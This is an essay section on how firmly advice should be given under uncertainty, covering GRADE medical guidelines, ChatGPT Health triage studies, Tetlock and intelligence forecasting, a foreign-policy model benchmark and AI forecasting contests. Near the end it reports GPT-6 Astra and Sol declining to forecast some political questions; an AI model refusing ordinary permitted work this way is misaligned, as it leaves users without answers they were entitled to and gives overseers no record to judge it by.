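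High-quality trials show that continued warfarin treatment prevents clots but causes more bleeding. Schünemann and colleagues conclude that the recommendation should be weak, because some patients fear another clot more, while others fear bleeding or dislike the treatment. They give severe infection as the opposite example. No randomised trial had compared prompt antibiotics with slower treatment, and the observational evidence was of low quality. Panels would still be very likely to strongly recommend prompt treatment, because its benefits clearly outweigh its downsides for most patients.

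GRADE still links the strength of a recommendation to the certainty of the evidence. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025) restates the normal rule that panels should make strong recommendations only when certainty is high or moderate. GRADE therefore supports part of the proposal, since weak evidence usually leads to weaker advice. But it rates the evidence for each question, not for a whole domain.

GRADE gives less support to declining to advise, though Schünemann and colleagues accept that a panel may sometimes make no recommendation. One example is the inherited blood disorder thalassaemia major. A transplant may cure the patient but carries a 33% risk of early death, while continued treatment means ongoing illness and an uncertain outlook. Patients may react so differently to that choice that only a discussion with a doctor makes sense. In most other cases, the handbook encourages panels to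 make a weak recommendation even when certainty is low. It quotes the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening and prevention: "Decision makers do not have the luxury of waiting for certain evidence."

### When weak evidence supports strong advice

GRADE recognises five situations in which a panel may make a strong recommendation despite low or very low certainty about an important effect.

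| Situation | What the panel knows | Strong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Life-threatening illness | Low certainty that a treatment helps | Use it |
| Doubtful benefit, clear harm | Low certainty of benefit, high certainty of harm or very high cost | Avoid it |
| Options that may work equally well | Low certainty that they are equal, high certainty that one does less harm | Use the less harmful one |
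| Options that do work equally well | High certainty that they are equal, low certainty that one does more harm | Avoid the possibly harmful one |
| Possible catastrophe | High certainty of a modest benefit, low certainty of a catastrophic harm | Avoid it |

Disseminated blastomycosis, a fungal infection that has spread through the body and can kill, is an example of the life-threatening case. Doctors know that amphotericin B is more toxic than the alternative, itraconazole, but have only low-quality evidence that it saves more lives. Suppose a panel judges the extra toxicity to be as bad as a 2% risk of death, and thinks there is a 50% chance that amphotericin B lowers the death rate by 10 percentage points and a 50% chance that it makes no difference. The average benefit is then 5 points, which outweighs the 2 points for toxicity, even though the panel sees a 50% chance that the drug works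 no better. The cost-loss rule uses the same reasoning. Schünemann and colleagues say that in all five situations, the panel would have little regret if later evidence proved it wrong.

Critics object that panels make strong recommendations on weak evidence far more often than these exceptions allow. In the cardiology guidelines that Yao and colleagues examined, 232 of the 504 recommendations with low-quality evidence were strong, and only 26 of those 232 fitted an exception. In oncology, 122 of 404 were strong, and 40 of those 122 fitted an exception. Three of the five exceptions support advice against a treatment, but about 90% of the strong cardiology recommendations on low-quality evidence favoured the intervention.

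These counts overstate the problem somewhat. Both societies use their own grading systems, so their panels were not breaking rules they had adopted. One strong recommendation that Yao and colleagues class as inappropriate is to calculate a patient's individual risks before a heart valve procedure and discuss them with the patient. Few people would want a trial before accepting this advice. But it seems unlikely that most of the 206 cardiology recommendations outside the exceptions are so harmless.

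Irish national guidelines that did use GRADE show a similar pattern, but with a better explanation. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* (Chong, Sharp and colleagues, 2023) found that 96 of 151 strong recommendations were based on evidence of low or very low certainty, or on no studies at all. Half of the guidelines dealt with emergencies, where good trials are scarce. Of the 78 recommendations that had some evidence, the researchers matched 55 to one of GRADE's exceptions, usually the one for life-threatening situations. Many of the others were about local procedures, such as which organisation should be responsible for a task. But none of the guidelines mentioned the exceptions, so a doctor reading them could not tell why the panel had been so firm.

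Chong and colleagues also cite earlier research into why panels do this. Some panel members worry that doctors will ignore a conditional recommendation, and the World Health Organization's strong recommendations are adopted at a higher rate than its weak ones. A panel that wants people to act therefore has a reason to sound firmer than its evidence allows. An assistant can avoid this problem by giving the reason along with the advice. For example, "Go now, because waiting could be fatal if this is what I suspect" is firm about what to do but leaves the diagnosis open.

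### How assistants handle medical advice

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Over the following days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested how well it judged how urgently a patient needs care, and reported the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as test results. They also varied details such as the patient's race and sex and whether a friend had played down the symptoms, and collected 960 answers in total.

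ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency for each case: staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department. Three physicians had independently set the correct level for each case. In the main test, ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 33 of 64 answers to emergencies. In a separate set of textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection), it did so in none of 128 answers.

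The second figure comes from only two conditions, so it isn't a general rate for emergencies. A severe asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one explanation, ChatGPT Health identified a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign that the patient was not breathing well enough, but then played it down, partly because the patient was "still speaking in full sentences". The other five errors concerned diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and all occurred when the message included laboratory results. One answer described normal potassium and creatinine as "reassuring". ChatGPT Health made no errors on ketoacidosis when it had only the symptoms, though the numbers are small.

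A safeguard also disappeared when the case of a man with suicidal thoughts included irrelevant test results. When the message gave only his symptoms, all 16 answers came with a banner linking to a crisis line. When it also included normal test results, none did, although his risk was the same.

When the physicians thought patients could stay at home, ChatGPT Health sent them to a doctor in 83 of 128 answers. For a man with a mild sore throat, it recommended too much care in 13 of 16 answers without test results and in none of 16 when a strep test was negative. That caution is easier to defend than the errors on asthma, because an unnecessary visit usually does much less harm than a missed emergency. By the same reasoning, ChatGPT Health should have favoured the emergency department when the physicians accepted either that or a visit within 24 to 48 hours, but it chose the less urgent option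 72.7% of the time.

General-purpose assistants also did well on clear emergencies in a smaller test from late 2025. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compared ChatGPT and Google's Gemini with the online symptom checker of NHS 111, a British health advice service. Both assistants sent all five emergency cases to the emergency department, while the symptom checker referred one to a nurse by telephone. Both assistants also overstated the urgency of a kidney infection.

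In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) question how much the ChatGPT Health result depends on the test's format. The original instructions required a single-letter answer for the level of care and prohibited clarifying questions. The researchers gave the same 60 cases, without the variations in patient details, to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but did not test ChatGPT Health itself.

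The six models answered four versions of the asthma and ketoacidosis cases. Under the original instructions, they recommended too little urgency in 17% of answers. When the researchers rewrote the messages in a patient's own words and let the models answer freely, the figure rose to 50%. When the models had to answer the rewritten messages with one letter, it was 21%.

All the free answers that counted as errors recommended same-day care. The scale had no level for that, so the language models used as judges placed these answers in the 24-to-48-hour category. A typical answer to the ketoacidosis case without test results was to check glucose and ketones at once, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or a check was impossible. A physician reviewed 23 of the free answers to the full set of cases and considered 20 safe. The physician also did not agree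 that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department immediately.

This reply weakens the headline figure but doesn't show that the assistants' advice was sound. The models produced new answers for each format, so any difference could come from a change in their advice or in how the judges scored it. The review was also small, and the physician was one of the researchers. Both studies score answers against doctors' opinions of written cases and don't follow real patients to see who came to harm, so neither provides a track record like a weather forecaster's.

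They also don't show whether the assistants' confidence matched their accuracy. Ramaswamy and colleagues required a confidence score with every answer, but their article doesn't compare those scores with the results, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT Health gave lower scores for asthma than for stroke. If it did, those scores could have been used to trigger a warning or a more cautious recommendation. If the scores were the same for both, it had the same fault as the internists on their hard cases.

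About 60% of the free answers that Fraile Navarro and colleagues collected made more urgent care depend on information the model did not have, such as a glucose reading or whether symptoms returned. This suggests that an assistant can be firm about each step even when the diagnosis is uncertain. The safety of such advice depends on whether the patient can and does carry out the check, which a test that ends after one answer cannot measure.

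## Foreign policy: a domain with a weak record

The proposal's case for holding back is strongest in foreign policy. Weather forecasters get quick feedback, and doctors can draw on randomised trials. But an official who recommends sanctions may wait years for a result, and nobody can see what would have happened without them. Intelligence organisations seldom score their own forecasts, so most of the evidence about skill in this field comes from a few studies.

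### Tetlock's experts

The best-known study is *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who followed 284 people from politics, universities, business and journalism for about 20 years. WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* puts the number of predictions they made at more than 82,000, while the Long Now Foundation puts it at 28,000. The larger number is probably a count of individual probabilities, since each forecast contained three.

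As Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, the experts saw three possible outcomes for each question and divided ten points among them according to how likely each seemed. For example, the outcomes might be that an economy would grow by less than 1.75%, by 1.75 to 3.25%, or by more than 3.25%. Tetlock scored the answers for calibration and for discrimination, also called resolution.

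Tetlock compared the experts' forecasts with those of specialists from other fields and with simple rules based on how often things had changed in the past. His crudest comparison was an imaginary chimpanzee throwing darts, which gave each of three outcomes an equal chance. Looking back on the results in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) report that experts struggled to beat outsiders on questions in their own field, and to beat base rates on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. Everyone's accuracy fell as the events were further in the future, at a rate that varied with the region, the period and the type of outcome.

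Tetlock also sorted the experts into "hedgehogs", who explain events through one big idea, and "foxes", who combine many smaller ones. The foxes forecast better and were less prone to overconfidence. But even the best forecasters accounted for only about 20% of the variation in outcomes, according to *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014), and they did far worse than the better statistical models.

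Critics think these results have made readers too skeptical of experts. The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert* that the questions were too hard for experts and too easy for chimps guessing at random. Tetlock left out what he called "dumb questions", which experts would have answered easily. He also sorted the possible outcomes into sensible ranges, which kept the chimp from making absurd guesses, such as that an economy would grow by 40%. Caplan adds that in the one major comparison with laypeople, psychology undergraduates at Berkeley did far worse than both the experts and the chimp. Quirk argues in *The trouble with experts* that experts have valuable information and advice in many areas of public policy, and that Tetlock's methods severely underestimate it.

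These critics are right that a test of hard predictions doesn't measure everything an expert knows. But ministers rarely need advice on easy predictions, such as whether Iceland will invade Norway. The experts' advantage was small on the contested questions that ministers ask about.

### Is long-range forecasting impossible?

Kahneman and Klein drew a stronger conclusion from Tetlock's study, that long-range political forecasting is impossible. They reasoned that because educated and experienced people had consistently failed to forecast better than newspaper readers, the fault had to lie in the environment. As an example, they asked what would have happened if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The twentieth century would have been very different, but nobody can say how.

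Tetlock's data can't support such a broad claim. His main questions were about events one, three or five years ahead, and Tetlock and colleagues stress that the study had no direct data on longer forecasts. Later work suggests that forecasting skill depends on both the question and how far ahead the forecast looks.

The Good Judgment Project showed that some people can forecast world politics well over shorter periods. In 2011 IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, began a tournament in which five university groups competed to make the most accurate forecasts. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 volunteers in the winning group made about 199 events over two years. One question was whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011. Someone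 who had read that most members were in favour, but didn't know the institution well enough to see how easily opponents could delay a vote, might have expected a quick yes.

The project randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams. The training taught them to start from the base rate in comparable cases, average several estimates and watch for wishful thinking. Mellers and other project members found that training, teamwork and grouping the best forecasters together improved both calibration and resolution. The gain in resolution is more informative, because better hedging alone could not have produced it.

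*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that the top 2% of forecasters, known as superforecasters, stayed highly accurate across hundreds of questions two years in a row. If they had merely been lucky, they should have slipped back towards the average in the second year. Part of their later success may have come from the elite teams the project placed them in. The project is good evidence that not all political forecasting is guesswork, but its questions looked only months to a year ahead, so it doesn't test Kahneman and Klein's claim about the long run.

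In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked a few forecasters how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The last forecasts came due in 2022. A follow-up by Tetlock and colleagues, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), gives the average 25-year forecasts of nuclear proliferation specialists and of the other forecasters.

| Country | Declared itself a nuclear power? | Specialists | Others |
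|---|---|---|---|
| India | Yes | 75% | 54% |
| North Korea | Yes | 72% | 52% |
| Pakistan | Yes | 71% | 51% |
| Iran | No | 52% | 46% |
| Iraq | No | 37% | 49% |
| Saudi Arabia | No | 6% | 14% |

When one case in which a country acquired nuclear weapons was paired at random with one in which a country didn't, specialists' 25-year forecasts gave the higher probability to the first case about 97% of the time, compared with 89% for other forecasters and 50% for guessing. Specialists had no such advantage in forecasting whether borders would change, where accuracy fell to about 75% at 25 years.

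These results come from very few people and events. Only 4 of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 counted as proliferation specialists, and only three countries changed status. The specialists also gave Iran a 52% chance, so their record depends partly on what happened there. If Iran had declared a bomb and its neighbours had followed, the specialists' advantage would have disappeared.

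Even so, the results suggest that a distant date alone doesn't make a political question impossible to forecast. The political scientist Daniel Treisman, commenting on the study, proposed that the regularity of the underlying causes matters most. A specialist can look for the technical means and motives a country needs to build a bomb, but borders change for too many different local reasons to be predicted this way. Treisman's own research found that the effect of economic development on democracy was easier to predict in the long run than in the short run. Kahneman and Klein's thought experiment works best for outcomes that depend on particular leaders.

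A longer time horizon also changes the probability an assistant should give. If the risk of nuclear war were 1% every year, independently of other years, the chance of at least one in a century would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An assistant could then be 99% confident that there will be no nuclear war this year and still think one is more likely than not within a hundred years.

### Overconfident officials and underconfident analysts

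Experts' opinions reach policy through officials, who also have to judge how sure to be. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners at four advanced military education programmes. In each survey, the officials judged how likely each of 30 to 40 statements was to be true, making 63,130 assessments in all. Most statements concerned present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

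Statements that officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Even when they answered 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50% to everything.

Like Carla's rain forecasts, the officials' answers were informative but overconfident. The statements they rated as more likely were true more often. But on the statements they rated at 90%, their Brier score was about 0.35, and it would have been about 0.25 if they had said 57% instead. Friedman found that 96% of the officials would have scored better by being less certain about every statement.

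The officials also tended to overestimate the chance that a statement was true. Friedman tested this by asking some officials for the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and others for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more than ISIS. The two average answers should add up to 100%. Across 280 such pairs of questions, the average total was 110%. Friedman calls this a bias towards false positives, and suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a claim could be true than how it could be false. Officials may therefore rate sanctions as more likely to succeed when asked whether they will work than when asked whether they will fail. Estimating both chances separately is a simple way to catch the error.

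Friedman also tested a remedy by having a random subset of officials first read a short explanation of how overconfident earlier groups had been, which took two minutes on average. Their Brier score was 0.274, against 0.291 for the others, and nearly all of the improvement came from greater caution. The effect is impressive for so little effort, but those who read it would still have done better on average by answering 50% every time. Each official took only one survey, so nobody knows how long the improvement lasts.

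The study measures quick intuitions, as Friedman acknowledges. Officials put less effort into a survey than into a real decision, and they answered without colleagues to challenge them. The choice of questions also matters, because a survey full of surprising facts would make almost anyone look overconfident. The survey focused on present facts, but Friedman also included some forecasts, and officials were even more overconfident on those, although they may have been harder.

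Real intelligence reports can show the opposite fault. Mandel and Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian government unit covering the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts attached numbers to their forecasts in internal drafts, and outside experts later checked what happened. The forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their Brier score was 0.074, far better than that of Friedman's officials.

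| Part of the score | Value |
|---|---|
| Reliability (penalty) | 0.016 |
| Resolution (credit) | 0.182 |
| Uncertainty | 0.240 |

The uncertainty term is close to its maximum of 0.25, so the analysts didn't get their low score by forecasting that rare events wouldn't happen. Their resolution accounts for 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best of Tetlock's experts. They were also underconfident, especially on difficult and important questions. When Mandel and Barnes made the analysts' forecasts more extreme, for example by reading 75% as 90%, the typical gap between stated and observed frequencies fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6.

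Several features of the work may explain the difference. Managers and colleagues reviewed the forecasts, and the analysts had to defend them to sceptical readers. The analysts also chose what to forecast, and never forecast much more than a year ahead. About a fifth of the forecasts with numbers were too vague to mark clearly right or wrong, and the main analysis left them out. When Mandel and Barnes included them with partial scores, the Brier score rose only to 0.090. A larger Canadian follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, again found good calibration with some underconfidence, and no evidence that the topics had simply been easy.

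An instruction to sound less sure about foreign policy would therefore have helped the officials Friedman studied but made the Canadian reports less useful. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, Mandel and Tetlock warn that indiscriminately warning analysts about overconfidence may make them underconfident. The direction and size of any correction should be based on the forecaster's own record. An AI assistant needs such a record too, because its errors can't be inferred from those of either group.

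### Events, effects and values

These studies mostly ask whether something is true or will happen. The aide in the foreign ministry needs to know more than that before advising the minister on sanctions. The decision involves three kinds of question:

- **Event:** Will the neighbouring state sign a border agreement by the end of next year?
- **Effect:** How much would sanctions raise or lower the chance that it signs?
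- **Value:** Would the agreement be worth the hardship and the lost trade?

Forecasting tournaments for people, and now for AI systems, mostly score questions about events, because a date and a clear definition settle the answer. The Canadian reports contained 3,881 judgements, of which 60% were plain forecasts. Another 15% were conditional ("if X happens, then Y is likely"), and the rest explained past or current events. Mandel and Barnes scored only the plain forecasts, so this excellent record covers only part of what the analysts told policy-makers.

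Effect questions are harder to score because only one policy is tried at a time. Suppose an adviser gives the state a 35% chance of signing with sanctions and a 25% chance without them, an estimated effect of 10 percentage points. If the government imposes sanctions and the state signs, the adviser looks right, but the state might have signed anyway. Many such cases could show whether the 35% forecasts were calibrated, but they wouldn't test the 25% forecasts, because nobody observed what would have happened without sanctions.

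Comparing states that faced sanctions with states that didn't can mislead, because governments don't choose their targets at random. Suppose they impose sanctions on 20 stubborn states and 4 give way, while 8 of 20 more flexible states give way without sanctions. Sanctions then seem to halve the success rate. But if only 1 of the stubborn states would have given way without them, sanctions quadrupled the rate among those states. Medical researchers avoid this problem by assigning treatments at random, which governments can hardly do with sanctions or wars.

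The political scientist Paul Poast raised a related complaint about forecasting research, and Tetlock and colleagues accept it. A policy-maker may be interested to hear that Iran has a 30% chance of openly going nuclear within a year, but it would be much more useful to know how that figure would change if the United States eased sanctions or threatened an attack. An assistant whose forecasts of events are well calibrated may still have no record of predicting the effects of policy choices.

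Outcomes can't settle questions of value. Two ministers might agree that sanctions would shorten a war by six months and impoverish a million people, and still disagree about whether to impose them. An assistant can say which policy follows from each minister's priorities, quite firmly if the likely effects are clear. But it can't use a track record to show which priorities are right.

People who predict events correctly can still give bad advice. Many people credit John Maynard Keynes with foreseeing in 1919 that the Treaty of Versailles would lead to German resentment and another war. But Tetlock and colleagues note that many critics of the treaty may later have been keen to appease Hitler.

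### Likelihood and the evidence behind it

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, US military planners put its chance of success at about 30%. The Joint Chiefs of Staff left out this figure in their report to President Kennedy and wrote that the plan had "a fair chance". The officer who wrote the report meant "not too good", but Kennedy took the phrase as encouraging.

US intelligence agencies now have rules intended to prevent such misunderstandings. The 2015 version of Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) sets standards for analysis and gives a numerical range for each expression of likelihood.

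| Expression | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

A shared scale makes claims clearer but not more accurate. Friedman had some officials answer with a similar list of expressions instead of numbers. Statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time, well below the directive's range for that phrase.

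ICD 203 separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for that judgement. Confidence depends on the quality and quantity of the sources, the reasoning, and how well the analyst understands the subject. An analyst could give a 50% chance both to a fair coin landing heads and to a coup in a closed country, but have high confidence in the first estimate and low confidence in the second because it rests on one doubtful informant. The directive forbids analysts to state a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, since "we have high confidence that a coup is unlikely" is easy to misread.

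A decision-maker can use this distinction to judge whether waiting is worthwhile. No research will improve the forecast for the coin, but one good source inside the country's army might move the estimate for the coup to 10% or 90%. If the minister can delay without much harm, low confidence about the coup is a reason to gather more information first. If an assistant says only "I'm not sure", the aide can't tell which of these situations the minister is in.

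Unlike the medical panels that use GRADE, intelligence analysts generally leave recommendations to policy-makers. This resembles the proposal's advice to hold back. The arrangement works in government because policy-makers have the job of deciding and can ask the analysts further questions. But a member of the public who consults an assistant may have nobody else to turn to.

### What AI models recommend

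The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI tested what language models recommend when they have to choose. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) uses 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Putting different countries into these scenarios produced 66,473 questions. In one scenario, a state has declared a border treaty void, calling it unequal, and wants the disputed area for its key natural resources. The model must advise the state either to accept the border or to send in troops and then negotiate.

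CSIS's *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* tested seven models from 2024, which differed widely on the use of force. In scenarios with two options, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose force about 17% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B about 45%. Only the scenarios about escalation showed statistically significant differences between models. Newer models may behave differently, so these percentages are a poor guide to current assistants.

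The advice also depended on the country and on the available options. Three models recommended force more than half the time when advising the United States or the United Kingdom, but none did so for China, India or Russia. One of them, Gemini 1.5 Pro, mostly recommended threatening force when that was added as a third option. A user who asks "Should we attack or back down?" may therefore get a more aggressive answer than one who asks what the choices are.

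Jensen and colleagues didn't mark any answer as correct, because they think foreign policy decisions often have no objectively correct answer. But if we assume each question has a single right answer, we can use disagreement between models to calculate a minimum error rate. Two models that choose force 17% and 45% of the time must disagree on at least 28% of the questions. At least one of them is wrong on each of those, so their error rates add up to at least 28%, and the less accurate model is wrong at least 14% of the time. We can't tell from this calculation which model is less accurate, or whether the other one is reliable.

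If there is no single right answer, models may disagree without either making an error. They might disagree about effects, with one predicting that an occupation will fail and another that it will succeed. Or they might predict the same result but differ on how much a broken treaty matters. A forced choice also exaggerates small differences. A model that slightly favors force and one that slightly favors restraint give opposite answers, even though an honest adviser with either view would call the decision close.

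Agreement between models is also weak evidence that their advice is reliable. The models mostly favoured cooperation, and CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* suggests that this preference may come from how often their training texts discuss Western-led international institutions. Models that learned from similar texts can share a mistake. If two assistants give a user opposite recommendations, the user has good reason to distrust a firm answer from either, but matching recommendations add much less support than two independent opinions would.

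Jensen and colleagues propose giving the same scenarios to scholars and foreign policy professionals. The comparison would show how far the models depart from expert opinion, but not whose advice was better, because the scenarios are invented and have no real outcomes to check the advice against.

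## AI forecasters: what their record shows by subject

An assistant should judge how firmly to advise on a subject by its own forecasting record, where one exists, rather than by that of human experts. Human experts have a poor record in foreign policy, for example, and an assistant that followed the proposal might take this as a reason to hold back. But a machine may find cues that people miss, or do worse than people if it can't look up today's news. Several organisations now keep records of AI forecasts, though these are more useful for comparing AI systems with good human forecasters than for showing which subjects the systems are good at.

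### Parity with superforecasters

The benchmark ForecastBench scores AI systems and people on questions about future events. Half of its questions are "dataset questions", which a program generates from regularly updated figures such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are "market questions" from forecasting platforms and prediction markets. In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as the traders' collective estimate of the event's probability.

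In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). Its earlier update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, had put the superforecasters ahead by 0.017 Brier points and projected that AI would catch up in November 2026.

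The best system came from Cassi AI. It breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, filters the results and combines forecasts from several models. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 41% of the time (p = 0.41). The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results can't prove that the systems are as accurate as the superforecasters, because a test with too few questions can miss a real difference.

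Cassi was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The Forecasting Research Institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill because many need judgement about one-off events. Dataset questions suit language models, which can quickly look up figures and work out base rates.

Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the comparison was unfair. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the result, but its main point is sound. The superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, mostly alone and with little chance to update them, while the AI systems kept improving. The two groups therefore answered different questions, and comparing them requires a statistical adjustment. The institute acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned to collect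 new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026.

### How much the market price explains

Another objection is that AI systems may just copy the market. ForecastBench gives forecasters a recent price for each market question, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a 0.994 correlation with those prices.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates how much forecasters add to the information in the market price. ForecastBench reports scores on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). A perfect forecaster gets 100, and one who always says 50% gets 50. In August 2026, a forecaster who submitted every market price unchanged would have scored 70.93 on market questions. ForecastBench's own baseline models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. The price accounted for nearly all of their apparent skill, and they would have scored higher by copying it exactly.

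Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had seen. None did significantly better once he allowed for the number of tests, since a few of 527 entries would look good by luck. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest. Both had seen the prices, so that access doesn't undermine the finding of parity, but it does mean they added only a little to what a crowd already knew. They had little room to add more, because half of the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%.

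Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on the US central bank's interest rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. According to its explanation of one forecast, the system relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before a rate cut in September 2025, superforecasters kept their forecast at 100% while the market stayed in the low 90s. Good Judgment presents this as superior judgement, but on that decision a forecast of 92% would have scored only 0.0064 Brier points worse than one of 100%.

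An assistant is right to copy a good market price for someone who only wants to know whether interest rates will fall. Copying becomes a problem when no market exists. Traders are unlikely to have priced the aide's question about sanctions and a neighbouring state, so a record built on market prices is weak evidence of how well the assistant would answer it.

### Live contests with professionals

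Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs contests that avoid an outdated human baseline. Ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records, answer some of the same new questions as the AI systems, or bots. The professionals can discuss the questions with each other, and the bots can't see their answers. Metaculus then compares the professionals' combined forecasts with the combined forecasts of the ten best bots, which it picks by their results on other questions.

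On a yes-or-no question that resolves "yes", the bots' score is 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability). A score of zero means the two teams did equally well. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average score for each season. The last column of the table converts that average into the probability the bots would have given the actual outcome if the professionals had given it 60%.

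| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' equivalent of the professionals' 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 54% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 55% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 50% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 49% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 60% |

The professionals have finished ahead every season, but their lead in summer 2026 was far too small to be statistically significant (p = 0.935). In July, Good Judgment still wrote that Metaculus's professionals were winning "by a large margin". Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026) reported the spring results in September. Individual professionals kept a larger advantage. Four of the ten beat every bot in summer, down from nine in spring.

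These results have changed some sceptics' minds. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, recalls writing a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close. He works with an AI forecasting company, but a public contest also supports his view. AI agents held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer cup that August.

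Most of these bots are specialised systems, not the assistants people ask for advice. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested eight recent general models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 287 questions in nine subjects. The models had to forecast as if it were 1 July 2026, and their search tools returned only material published before that date.

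Without search, the best model scored 55.0 on the Brier Index, only five points more than a constant forecast of 50% would score. With search, the top five models scored 57 to 58. On the 54 questions that also had a market price, the top models matched the market, even though Wang and colleagues had blocked prediction-market sites. That result is better evidence of independent skill than ForecastBench's market questions provide, though the models may still have read news stories that quoted the prices.

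Models that read more pages gained more from search. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate model without tools, but it read less than one page per question and improved by only 2.4 points with search. A good score from an hour of research therefore doesn't show how accurate an assistant will be when it answers from memory.

Wang and colleagues also found that on about a quarter of the questions, the agents did worse on average than a constant 50%. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 75% every time will do worse than a constant 50% on a quarter of questions, so this result doesn't necessarily show a weakness, as they suggest it does. The faults in the agents' research are more revealing, such as sometimes preferring unofficial reports to newer official statements.

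GPT-6 Astra and its sister model GPT-6 Sol declined to forecast some questions, mostly political ones. They were already more cautious on some subjects than others, as the proposal recommends, but a model can't build a record on questions it declines to answer.

### Accuracy by subject

Two studies break down AI forecasters' results by subject. They tested older models without search, so the differences between subjects are more informative than the scores.

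*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 150 yes-or-no questions from forecasting platforms, 25 on each of six subjects. The questions dated from January to July 2025, after the models' training data ended. Each model answered each question once from memory and once with up to ten news extracts from before the question opened. The table shows the range of accuracy across the four models.

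| Subject | From memory | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 84–88% | 76–84% |
| Politics | 64–72% | 64–72% |
| Technology | 64–72% | 48–68% |
| Entertainment | 52–68% | 40–56% |
| Sports | 48–60% | 56–64% |
| Finance | 40–56% | 52–68% |

The models did best on geopolitics, the subject on which they would hold back most under the proposal. With 25 questions per subject, a score of 84% could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 65% to 94%. The gap between geopolitics and finance is probably too large to be luck, but the order of the subjects between them is unreliable.

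Giving the models news extracts narrowed that gap. All four became more accurate on finance, while three became less accurate on geopolitics. The extracts also caused new errors. One model had correctly predicted that applications for MATS, an academic programme, would open in March. When given the extracts, it misinterpreted MATS as the Mid-America Trucking Show and changed its answer to "no".

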